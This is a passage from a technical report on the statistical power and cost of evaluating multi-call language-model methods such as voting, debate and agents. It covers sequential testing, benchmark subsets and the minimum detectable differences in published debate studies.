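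These ranges come from missing information, not sampling error, so narrowing them doesn't reduce the number of questions a comparison needs. It also rarely settled the comparison, because the range for the average gain still included zero in 17 of the 18 pools. With the full answer counts, the gain from the extra eight votes was between 0.19 and 0.56 points on SuperGPQA and between −0.22 and 3.33 points elsewhere. Even if pooling brought V down to 0.01, detecting a half-point gain would take about 3,100 questions.

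### Debate and agents

Answers in a pool are interchangeable because each came from the same prompt. In a debate, only the initial answers are interchangeable. Twenty initial answers can form 1,140 groups of three, but every group would need new calls for its second round, since each agent's prompt would contain different answers. An evaluator who has run a three-agent debate can reuse its initial answers to score a single call and a three-call vote, but a fair nine-call vote would need six more answers per question.

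Agents have the same problem at every step. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) write the agent's next action as a function of all previous actions and observations. A command from one run might refer to a file that doesn't exist in another. But complete runs are interchangeable, so an evaluator could calculate pass@3 for the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten times per task.

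A stored run can sometimes show what would have happened if it had ended earlier. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) replays one long reasoning trace to test many rules for when a model should stop thinking and answer. The replay gives the same stopping decisions as a live test, provided the rule doesn't alter the reasoning. Similarly, a stored agent run can show the effect of a lower step limit only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on knowing the limit.

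### Repeating only some tasks

The LiveCodeBench design by Cheng and colleagues repeats 220 of 880 tasks and gives 30.6% narrower intervals. Most of that reduction comes from estimating the average over a fixed set of 4,400 planned runs.

Suppose the overall success rate is 50% and the two runs disagree on 5% of the repeated tasks. A random sample of 1,100 runs leaves out some tasks, and the resulting score has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the sample includes at least one run of every task, differences in difficulty between tasks add no error. The remaining error comes only from the unseen runs, so the standard error falls to 0.44 points and the variance is 89% lower. Cheng and colleagues' median reduction in mean squared error was similar, at 87%. Their intervals shrink by less because the intervals guarantee coverage for any possible pattern of outcomes.

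The median reduction in interval width was 3% with 15 repeated tasks, 19% with 88, 31% with 220 and 33% with 440, so most of the benefit came from the first 220. Skipping some tasks to make room for the repeats made intervals about 30% wider than random sampling did.

The narrow intervals apply only to the planned runs. For new runs on the same tasks, Cheng and colleagues give an additional margin, which is two points on each side with 4,400 planned runs and an extra 5% chance of error. For a claim about new tasks, the evaluator has to include the variance between tasks again. If that variance is 0.15, the uncertainty with 880 tasks is about 2.6 points in either direction, even with unlimited runs.

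### Testing before all the instances are in

*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that evaluators routinely stop runs early, and that tests designed for a fixed sample size are invalid when the stopping point depends on the data. Checking results during a run and stopping once one method is clearly ahead is tempting when each instance needs dozens of calls.

In the earlier example, about 50 of 1,000 teams wrongly declared a difference between a method and its own copy. More teams will make this error if they test repeatedly as results come in, because each test is another opportunity for a random difference to cross the significance threshold. If each team tests after every 200 instances, up to 1,000, and stops at the first significant result, about 142 will wrongly declare a difference. With a test after every 100 instances, about 193 will.

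If the evaluator can fix the number of looks in advance, a stricter threshold prevents the extra false positives that repeated looks cause. For five equally spaced looks, Pocock's method requires a z-score of 2.41 at each one instead of 1.96, and the planned maximum N must rise by about 23% to keep 80% power. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires 4.56 at the first look but only 2.04 at the last, and it raises the maximum N by about 3%. It rarely stops very early, which suits an evaluator who mainly wants to avoid paying for more calls once the result is obvious.

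Other methods let the evaluator check the results after every instance, and treat the evidence as winnings from a series of bets. The evaluator starts with one unit of wealth and bets a fixed fraction of it on method A each time the methods disagree. With a fraction of 0.2, a win for A multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and a win for B multiplies it by 0.8. If the methods are equally good, the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) explains that, by Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time and declare A better if the wealth has reached 20. The running total is called an *e-process*. Ordinary p-values need special corrections before evaluators can combine them in this way, according to *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential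 Experiments* (2026).

To test for a difference in either direction, the evaluator keeps two accounts, one betting on each method, and concludes that the methods differ if either account reaches 40. The evaluation stops at that point, or at 981 instances if neither account reaches 40. The approximate figures in this table compare the procedure with a fixed test on 981 instances, which has 80% power to detect a four-point difference when the methods disagree on 20% of instances.

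| True difference (points) | Average instances used | Chance of detection, sequential | Chance of detection, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 4 | 710 | 65% | 80% |
| 2 | 910 | 18% | 29% |

The saving is large only when the true difference is much bigger than the evaluator planned for. With a four-point difference, the test uses 28% fewer instances on average but misses the difference more often. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, also warns that close models may need almost the full benchmark. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) gives an example from the 20 highest-scoring of 395 models on a public leaderboard. Halfway through MMLU, its method had established only half of the 190 pairwise orderings among them.

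Stopping early also exaggerates the gain, though the evaluator can still trust its direction. In the four-point example, an evaluation can stop after 250 instances and 50 disagreements only if the disagreements split at least 37 to 13, which is an observed gain of at least 9.6 points.

The instances have to arrive in random order, since a benchmark sorted by topic or difficulty could favour one method at the start. Random order also makes it possible to draw conclusions about a fixed benchmark from part of it. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) uses this approach to compare older GPT-style models on groups of HellaSwag questions, with one bet per paired outcome. Shuffling isn't enough when several instances share a source, because separate bets on related instances would count the same evidence repeatedly. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* therefore places one bet on each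 group's average score.

### Stopping when an estimate is precise enough

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from UK AISI that stops sampling when the estimate of a model's score is precise enough, regardless of the direction of the result. The software fits a Bayesian model to the results so far. It stops sampling a question, or a whole task, once the 97% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 97% probability, if the Bayesian model is right) is less than five points wide. A second rule ends sampling when the interval has nearly stopped shrinking. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before checking it, so that the evaluation doesn't end before a rare success can appear.

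Pilditch tested the method on nine evaluations, each with about 200 questions and ten planned runs per question. All the planned runs went ahead while the software recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, and the score at that point differed from the score over all runs by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

Part of the saving comes from starting with a plan that has many runs per question. Suppose the between-instance and within-instance variances are both 0.125, as in the first section's example. With 200 questions, the standard error is 2.6 points with ten runs each and 3.1 with two. An evaluator could therefore avoid 80% of the runs, with little loss of precision, by planning two per question from the start. In that example, even unlimited runs would leave a 97% interval about 11 points wide, so the evaluation could not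 meet the five-point target and only the second rule could end it.

A narrow interval may also miss the true value. In Pilditch's simulation of right-or-wrong scores, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch states explicitly that the method guarantees width, not coverage. The method is a sensible way to save money when describing one model, but an evaluator deciding whether debate beats voting needs a test with a controlled error rate.

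### Part of an agent benchmark

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results to see how often part of an agent benchmark gives the same conclusion as the whole. Each replay revealed two agents' results on a random share of the tasks. Huang then used a bootstrap rule to declare one agent better, declare it not better, or leave the comparison unresolved. A share of the tasks counted as sufficient if it covered the different groups of tasks and the rule contradicted the full benchmark in at most 5% of cases and left at most 25% of comparisons unresolved.

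| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed to tell which agent scores higher | Share needed to tell whether the lead exceeds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps) | 585 | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 25% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 500 | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | more than 95% | 35% |

Judged by wrong conclusions alone, much smaller shares of the tasks would have seemed sufficient. On SWE-bench Verified, a quarter of the tasks kept wrong conclusions below the limit, but only because the rule left 94% of comparisons unresolved. Running the cheapest tasks first was worse. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter accounted for only 11.5% of the cost but never covered all three customer-service domains in the required proportions.

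The figures for SWE-bench are high partly because the target is demanding. An agent that solves one more task out of 300 than another counts as better, although a lead of a third of a percentage point is almost no evidence of which would do better on new tasks. Few evaluators would want to pay for 95% of a benchmark to reproduce such a result. The requirement to cover every code repository in proportion also raises the figures. When Huang relaxed it by one task per repository, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough.

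*ParEvalLayer* (2026) turns similar replays into a reporting tool that can request more outcomes or report that the budget is too small to decide. Neither work tests a rule that checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first clear answer, so an evaluator who stops this way still needs one of the sequential methods above.

### Cutting individual runs short

Evaluators can also save money by ending an agent's run early, but an unfinished run may have no score. Cheng and colleagues prove that if every outcome depends on the last step, partial runs provide no information about the average score, no matter how the evaluator chooses which runs to continue.

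In *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026), Feldman and Romano address a case where outcomes can arrive early. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, the method estimates how often an event occurs by deciding which runs to continue, and it stays within budget on average. Cheng and colleagues instead set a limit that no evaluation can exceed. In a follow-up, Lotan and colleagues predict, before each task, an upper limit on the number of steps an agent will need. They continue a random selection of runs far enough to check the limit, and weight each observed failure by one divided by its chance of selection.

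If a quarter of the runs continue, each failure among them counts four times. This weighting keeps the average right but adds noise. With a true failure rate of 10%, the variance per task rises from 0.09 to 0.39, which is slightly worse than running a random quarter of the tasks to the end and ignoring the rest. Lotan and colleagues reduce this noise by adding a predicted failure rate for each task and correcting it with the observed outcomes. The correction keeps the average right even when the predictions are poor, but the variance falls substantially only if the predictions distinguish hard tasks from easy ones.

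*EarlyEval* (2026) predicts the final result of an agent's run from its first part, using reference answers and other agents' past runs. These predictions need the same safeguard as scores from a model judge, so the evaluator should let a random subset of runs finish and use their results to correct the predictions.

### Chosen subsets and random ones

Researchers have also tried to find a few instances that stand in for a whole benchmark. An early example, tinyBenchmarks (Polo et al., 2024), uses the results of many earlier models to group questions that separate models in similar ways, then picks a representative from each group.

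Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested such methods on results from several hundred models. For each subset, they found the smallest score gap between two models at which it ranked them in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. With ten MMLU questions, the gap was 12.5 points for tinyBenchmarks and 20 points for a random sample. With 500 questions, it was two points for both. On the larger benchmarks, random samples were competitive with these methods from about 250 questions. Another method, Anchor Points, did much better with ten questions (3.5 points on MMLU-Pro) but was the worst with 1,000.

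Agreement on the order is a weaker standard than 80% power because it doesn't require a significant result. The true difference has to be only 0.84 standard errors instead of 2.80. With 500 random questions and a V of 0.25, the sample-size formula gives 1.9 points for agreement on the order, which is close to Yauney and colleagues' two points. It gives 6.3 points for 80% power. An evaluator who reads their figures as minimum detectable differences would choose far too few questions.

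Small subsets are most useful for separating very different models. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models of the same size on MMLU-Pro, and in 51% of the pairs the two models scored within five points of each other, too close for any 25-question subset to rank reliably. Two multi-call methods built on one model often differ by even less, so a random sample is the better default for comparing them. It needs no earlier results, and the formulas for N apply to it directly.

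### New instances and new models

A large pool can make the score on each stored question very precise without showing how the method would do on other questions. In Bahuguna's results, moving from one call to a 64-call vote gave Qwen the 2.7-point gain mentioned earlier over all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. But on the 151 questions Bahuguna had set aside to confirm the first findings, Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% either way. The whole gain came from the other 47 questions, where it must have been about 11 points. The Llama model showed the reverse pattern, gaining 5.3 points on the 151 questions and almost nothing on the 47. Someone who had only the 47 questions, with 64 answers to each, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models.

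Huang states the same limit for partial benchmarks. Shuffling completed results shows how conclusions depend on which tasks came first, but it can't show how the agents would perform on future tasks.

Stored outputs support even weaker conclusions about new models. The share of tasks that was sufficient in Huang's replays depends on how far apart the agents' scores were on those leaderboards, and a team comparing two versions of one agent will usually face smaller gaps. Subsets like those of tinyBenchmarks rely on questions that separated earlier models, but a stronger model may answer all of them correctly. An evaluator also cannot use one model's pool to tell how often another model's wrong answers agree, so the best vote size may change with the model. Collecting 20 new answers to each of 50 randomly chosen questions takes 1,000 calls and would give a rough estimate of how noisy each vote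 size is before the evaluator commits to the full benchmark.

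## Published comparisons: what studies of multi-call methods could detect

Most readers of a published comparison have only the two accuracies, the number of questions and perhaps the number of runs. They can use these to estimate the smallest difference the study could have detected, but they usually have to assume a discordance rate because they don't have the stored outputs.

### An effect too large to miss

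*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The model proposes and rates possible next steps, and the search continues from the five best. This tree search solved 74% of 100 puzzles. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step in one response, solved 4%, and a vote over 100 such responses solved 9%.

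The accuracies of two methods, a and b, are enough to bound their discordance rate d. It is at least the gap between a and b and at most the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b. For accuracies of 74% and 9%, d must lie between 0.65 and 0.83. Even at 0.83, the minimum detectable difference with 100 puzzles is 26 points, so the sample was easily large enough to detect a gain of 65 points.

The tree search cost $0.74 per puzzle, compared with $0.47 for 100 chain-of-thought responses. At least one of those 100 responses was correct on 49% of puzzles. This baseline is more demanding than the vote, and it is realistic because a simple program can check whether an expression makes 24. Against it, the tree search's lead shrinks to 25 points, which is still just detectable at the highest possible d (0.77). The puzzles were all hard, ranked 901st to 1,000th on a puzzle website, so the result is weak evidence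 about easier puzzles or other tasks.

### Six studies of debate

Debate studies usually report much smaller differences. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) compared several debate methods with self-consistency and other prompting methods, mostly using GPT-3.5. Its seven datasets included 1,273 medical exam questions (MedQA) and only 50 counter-intuitive arithmetic questions (CIAR).

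Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks, running each test three times. Each debate used about six calls. The paper lists only the sizes of the complete test sets, but most of its scores are consistent with samples of 500 questions. The programming scores are consistent with 164 problems on HumanEval and 257 on MBPP.

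In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five agents answer questions from seven datasets, then compared a vote over those answers with the result after two to five rounds of debate. Their scores are consistent with sample sizes of 100 arithmetic problems, 126 logic questions, 272 medical questions and 300 questions from each of the other four datasets.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 configurations of several methods, mainly on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. One method was mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of a model answer a question, further layers of copies combine the answers, and a final call writes the result.

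Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, studied problem drift, their term for answers getting worse as a debate goes on. Three agents debated each question for seven rounds. *The Cost of Consensus* compared debate among ten agents with self-correction, in which ten agents revise their answers alone. Both methods ended with a vote after three rounds.

### How often the methods disagree

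Only the last of these papers gives enough detail to calculate d. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with awkward numbers, debate and self-correction disagreed on 9.0% of answers with a Qwen model, 11.7% with Llama and 39.0% with Ministral. In a separate test of the Qwen model at a higher temperature, the two methods disagreed on 19.0% of answers to difficult MMLU questions.

Wang's rule of thumb gives a paired variance of about 0.23 or 0.24 in all four cases, which is too high for three of them and too low for Ministral. The two methods have identical first-round figures in the paper, which suggests that they started from the same answers. The rule can fail when methods share outputs.

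The table below therefore uses discordance rates of 0.10 and 0.20, except where the paper or the accuracies provide a better figure. The detectable differences assume 5% significance, 80% power and one run of each method. Where a study averaged three runs, the detectable difference could be as much as 42% smaller than the table shows, but only if all the disagreement came from run-to-run noise.

| Comparison | Instances × runs | Calls per instance | Reported difference (points) | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
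|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues: tree search minus 100-call vote, Game of 24 | 100 × 1 | $0.74 against $0.47 | +65 | at most 26 |
| Smit and colleagues: debate minus self-consistency, MedQA | 1,273 × 1 | 4–12 against 5 | +1 or +4 | 2.5–3.5 |
| The same, medical questions from MMLU | 123 × 1 | 4–12 against 5 | −5 | 8.0–11.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues: Du and colleagues' debate minus chain of thought, MMLU | 500 × 3 | 6 against 1 | −6.0 | 4.0–5.6 |
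| The same paper: AgentVerse debate minus chain of thought, CommonsenseQA | 500 × 3 | about 6 against 1 | −2.1 | 4.0–5.6 |
| Choi and colleagues: two-round debate minus vote, arithmetic | 100 × 1 | 15 against 5 | −23 | 14 |
| The same, CommonsenseQA | 300 × 1 | 15 against 5 | +2.7 | 5.1–7.2 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues: debate minus self-consistency, MMLU-Pro | 1,000 × 1 | 8 against 10 | +1.3 | 2.8–4.0 |
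| The same: mixture-of-agents minus self-consistency | 1,000 × 1 | 16 against 10 | +2.7 | 2.8–4.0 |
| Becker and colleagues: change in drifting debates after regenerating bad rounds, MMLU-Pro | 373 × 3 samples | 21, plus votes | −3.6 | 2.6–3.7 |
| *The Cost of Consensus*: debate minus self-correction, Ministral, GSM-Hard | 100 × 3 | 30 each | −27.6 | 17.5 |
| The same, Llama, GSM-Hard | 100 × 3 | 30 each | −1.7 | 9.6 |
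| The same, Qwen, GSM-Hard | 1,017 × 3 | 30 each | −2.2 | 2.6 |
| The same, Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 100 × 3 | 30 each | −6.0 | 8.9–12.5 |

Because d is usually an assumption, the last column is only a rough guide. The measured rates run from 9% to 39%, and going from the lowest to the highest doubles the detectable difference and quadruples the required number of questions. A paper could remove this guesswork by reporting, for each comparison, how many questions only the first method got right and how many only the second did.

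### Picking the best of many configurations

A method with many settings has more chances to get a lucky score. Smit and colleagues ran twelve configurations of Du and colleagues' debate method on the 50 CIAR questions, and accuracy ranged from 34% to 56%. If all twelve were equally good, and for any two of them one was right and the other wrong on a quarter of the questions, the best and worst would still differ by about 16 points on average.

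In the same situation, the best of the twelve would average about 8 points above its true accuracy. Self-consistency had two configurations on this dataset, and the better one would average about 3 points above its true accuracy. Comparing the best scores would therefore favor debate by roughly 5 points. The actual best score was 56% for both methods.

Smit and colleagues conclude that debate is unusually sensitive to its settings. The CIAR results are weak evidence for this, but the results on 500 CosmosQA questions, which test commonsense reading, are stronger. Accuracy on those questions ranged from 31% to at least 44%, while chance would explain a spread of only about 5 points. Smit and colleagues also chose each method's settings using other datasets of the same type, which avoids favoring settings that did well on the test questions by luck. With these settings, self-consistency and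 Medprompt, neither of which uses debate, scored higher than every debate method on the medical datasets.

The study's most striking result came from telling agents how often to agree with each other. On 376 medical exam questions, this raised one debate method's accuracy by about 15 points and another's by about 5. The first gain is far above the detectable difference of 4.6 to 6.5 points, while the second is borderline. The study then applied a 90% agreement setting to the full MedQA dataset, which includes the 376 questions, so this test was not entirely independent of the choice of setting.

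The summary of best results also understates self-consistency's accuracy on MedQA. It lists 64% for debate and 60% for self-consistency, but the appendix includes a self-consistency configuration that scored 63%. (The appendix seems to have swapped the MedQA and MMLU columns. A cost of $3.82 for one call per question fits MedQA's 1,273 questions, not the 123 from MMLU.) With the 63% result, debate leads by one point, which is too small a difference to detect reliably even on MedQA.

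### Which baseline, and for which question

Choi and colleagues gave debate three times as many calls as the vote, or more with extra rounds. The vote used the agents' answers from before the debate, so the comparison tests whether discussion improves on answers the evaluator already has. The evaluator can reject debate without an equal-compute test if it loses, as it did by 23 points on arithmetic, because the vote is more accurate with fewer calls. But if debate wins, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the discussion helped or ten more votes would have done as well. In Huang and colleagues' test, for example, debate beat a three-call vote but lost to a nine-call vote.

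With the Qwen model, the vote's average accuracy across the seven datasets was 3.1 points higher than that of a two-round debate. The entire lead came from the arithmetic problems, the smallest dataset. On the other six, debate was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. With Llama, the vote's advantage was more widespread, with a lead on five of the seven datasets.

Choi and colleagues say voting performs on par with debate in most cases. Their data don't show a reliable advantage for debate, but the data also can't establish that the two methods are equivalent. On CommonsenseQA, with 300 questions and a discordance rate of 0.10, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about 0.3 points in favour of voting to 5.7 in favour of debate.

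Zhang and colleagues mainly compared debate with a single chain-of-thought response. None of the five debate methods was significantly better than this baseline in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. This is a strong negative result for debate as they implemented it, because the baseline used about a sixth of the calls. But they tested significance by comparing each method's scores from three runs, which accounts for noise between runs but treats the questions as fixed.

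On CommonsenseQA with GPT-4o-mini, for example, the AgentVerse debate method scored 80.7% and chain of thought scored 82.9%. Both scores varied by less than half a point between runs, so the gap is significant under this test. For a claim about other, similar questions, the standard error would be 1.4 to 2.0 points, and the gap would not be significant.

Prompts can also make a comparison unfair, which a larger sample won't fix. On MMLU, Du and colleagues' debate method scored 74.7%, six points below chain of thought, but its agents had not been told to reason step by step. When Zhang and colleagues added that instruction, debate rose to 84.1%, above both chain of thought (80.7%) and self-consistency (82.1%). The six-point loss was probably real, but much of it came from the prompt. AgentVerse had a different advantage on HumanEval, where it scored 85.6% against 78.1% for chain of thought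 because it could run its programs and see the results.

Zhang and colleagues also report that debates between GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model did better than chain of thought. Their mixed version of Du and colleagues' method averaged 76.7%, compared with a chain-of-thought baseline of 72.5%, which is the average of the two models' separate scores. GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 77.0% with chain of thought, so a user could have matched the mixed debate with a single call to the better model. The result is evidence about how the two models combine, but it doesn't show that combining them is worth the extra calls.

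### Gains at equal compute

Evaluators use equal-compute comparisons to find which method makes the best use of a given compute budget. They first have to decide what to hold equal. In *The Cost of Consensus*, debate and self-correction both used 30 calls per question, but debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens because each agent had to read the others' answers. Wunderlich and colleagues instead estimated processing time, including the time needed to move the model's weights within the hardware.

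The tested budgets ranged up to about 20 times that of a single chain-of-thought response, which scored 64.3% on MMLU-Pro. The best self-consistency configuration scored 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%. Self-consistency stopped improving at around ten samples, so using the rest of the budget for more samples would probably not have closed the gap. Comparing the best configurations within a large budget is fairer than giving every method the same small number of calls.

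But 1,000 questions are too few to detect the smaller gain. A lead of 1.3 points is 13 more correct answers, which is significant only if debate and self-consistency disagreed on at most 44 questions (4.4%). That is well below every disagreement rate measured in *The Cost of Consensus*. The 2.7-point lead of mixture-of-agents is significant if the methods disagreed on at most 19% of questions, which is plausible.

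Both gains also come from comparing each method's best configuration, and self-consistency has only one setting to vary, while debate and mixture-of-agents have two. If ten configurations were equally good and any two disagreed on 10% of questions, the highest-scoring one would score, on average, 1.1 points above its true accuracy. Picking the best configuration could therefore explain much of debate's lead. Mixture-of-agents has better support because many of its configurations did well for their cost, although all of them were tested on the same 1,000 questions.

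To detect a true gain of 1.3 points with 80% power, an evaluator would need about 4,600 questions at a discordance rate of 0.10 and 9,300 at 0.20. Detecting a gain of 2.7 points would take 1,100 to 2,200. MMLU-Pro has roughly 12,000 questions, so even the largest of these tests is possible, though it would make more sense to run it on each method's best configuration than on all 34.

### The 385-question rule

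Becker and colleagues chose their sample sizes with a standard survey formula. For a margin of error of five points at 95% confidence, assuming an accuracy of 50%, it gives

N = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.2,

which they round up to 385. They then reduce the number for smaller datasets by dividing 385 by 1 + 384/(size of the dataset). This leaves 373 questions for MMLU-Pro and 226 for GPQA. IFEval, a test of following instructions, is an exception with 541.

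The rule suits the study's main purpose, estimating how often debates drift. It requires no pilot, and it assumes the worst case, an accuracy of 50%, so most estimates are more precise than the rule requires. For example, 6.6% of debates drifted on StrategyQA, and with 330 questions the margin of error is only 2.7 points. Becker and colleagues also drew three random samples from each dataset instead of running one sample three times. On MMLU-Pro, the three samples would contain nearly 1,100 different questions.

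A study with a five-point margin of error on each method's accuracy can easily miss a five-point difference between two methods. If both accuracies are near 50%, an unpaired analysis of 385 questions has only 28% power to detect that difference. A paired analysis has about 60% power if the methods disagree on 20% of questions, and it reaches 80% only if they disagree on no more than about 12%.

The reduction for small datasets applies only when estimating accuracy on the benchmark itself, because it assumes that no questions outside the benchmark are of interest. When used to estimate performance on similar questions in general, a sample of 226 questions has a margin of error of 6.5 points rather than 5.

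The rule's limits matter for Becker and colleagues' tests of ways to prevent drift. On MMLU-Pro, an average of 49.0 out of 373 debates drifted. Adding an agent that gives feedback lowered this to 39.7, a reduction of 2.5 percentage points, and regenerating the bad round lowered it to 35.7, a reduction of 3.6 points. With all three samples combined, the detectable difference is 2.6 to 3.7 points, so the first reduction is slightly too small to detect and the second is borderline. Accuracy also improved only slightly, by 3.6 points for feedback with a weaker model and 2.1 points for regeneration with a stronger one.

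The feedback and regeneration tests had another advantage that users would not have, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to intervene. They did this to separate the effect of the remedy from the difficulty of detecting drift. Their automatic detector had a precision of only 0.15, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

### The case for 100 questions

*The Cost of Consensus* used 1,017 GSM-Hard problems for its main model but only 100 questions for each of the other five combinations of model and dataset. The paper argues that a random sample of 100 is unbiased, that a 9.8-point margin of error is enough to find large effects, and that running ten agents for three rounds on more questions would be expensive.

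The argument holds for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where debate scored 27.6 points below self-correction. Even with a discordance rate of 0.39, that gap is almost five standard errors for a single run on 100 questions. Someone who only wanted to know whether debate seriously harmed this model did not need 1,000 questions.

In the other four combinations with 100 questions, the differences were between 1.7 and 6.0 points. The study could have detected even the largest, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard, only if most of the disagreement was run noise. The argument that small samples are enough for large effects therefore doesn't apply to these results, because the effects weren't large.

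The paper nevertheless reports two of the four as highly significant. It seems to calculate its confidence intervals as if three runs on 100 questions were 300 independent observations, the pooling that Miller warns against. For example, it reports a margin of 5.6 points for an accuracy of 57.3%, but a single run on 100 questions would have a margin of 9.7 points.

Some of the p-values also don't match the published counts. On MMLU-Hard, Ministral's self-correction produced ten more correct answers than debate across the three runs. The paper reports a p-value of 0.002, but the corrected McNemar test it specifies can't give a value below 0.004 for a lead of ten, even if debate was never right on a question that self-correction got wrong. For Llama on GSM-Hard, self-correction alone was right 20 times and debate alone 15 times, which gives a p-value of 0.50 instead of the reported 0.155. The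 Llama result is not significant with either p-value, but the Ministral result deserves less confidence than its reported p-value suggests.

GSM-Hard had another 917 usable problems, so the same budget could also have covered 300 different problems run once each instead of 100 problems run three times. With a discordance rate of 0.19, the 300-problem design can detect a difference of about 7 points. The 100-problem design can match that only if all the disagreement is run-to-run noise. Otherwise, its detectable difference could be as high as 12 points.

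A large effect can still be misleading. In an earlier test on MMLU-Hard, with responses limited to 350 tokens, Ministral scored 40.7% with debate and 67.0% with self-correction. The gap of 26.3 points would be easy to detect with 100 questions. But 82.2% of the agents' final responses in the debate were unreadable, mostly because they ran out of space before giving an answer. When the researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the gap fell to 3.3 points. (Almost all the GSM-Hard answers were readable, so the same fault doesn't explain the 27.6-point gap there.)

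### What the evaluations cost

Smit and colleagues list the cost of every configuration. With GPT-3.5, one call for each of the 1,273 MedQA questions cost $3.82, or 0.3 cents per question. Self-consistency with five calls cost about $19, and Du and colleagues' debate method cost between $15 and $49, depending on the number of agents and rounds. Running both five-call self-consistency and a six-call debate cost about $43, and comparing them could detect a difference of 2.5 to 3.5 points.

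These costs are nearly exact multiples of the single-call price, so they hardly reflect the longer prompts that agents read in later rounds. Token counts show the difference better. In *The Cost of Consensus*, a Qwen debate used 17,401 tokens per MMLU-Hard question and scored 60.7%. A single response with a larger token allowance and an instruction to check its work scored 66.7% with 619 tokens. At the same price per token, one debate would cost as much as 28 such responses. The comparison used 100 questions, which is enough to establish the difference in cost but leaves the difference in accuracy uncertain.

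Agents that use tools cost far more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per run. At that price, running two agents once on each of 500 tasks costs about $1,840. If the agents' results differ on 20% of tasks, the comparison can detect a difference of 5.6 points. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 3,900 tasks and $14,400, and few agent benchmarks have that many tasks.

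An average like this hides large differences between models and tasks, and prices change quickly, so token counts are more useful for planning. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, one of Bjarnason and colleagues' coding-agent attempts at a task (about 426,000 tokens) would cost 43 cents, and two agents could attempt 500 tasks once each for $426. Detecting a two-point difference on those tasks requires each agent to attempt every task nine times, which would cost about $3,800.
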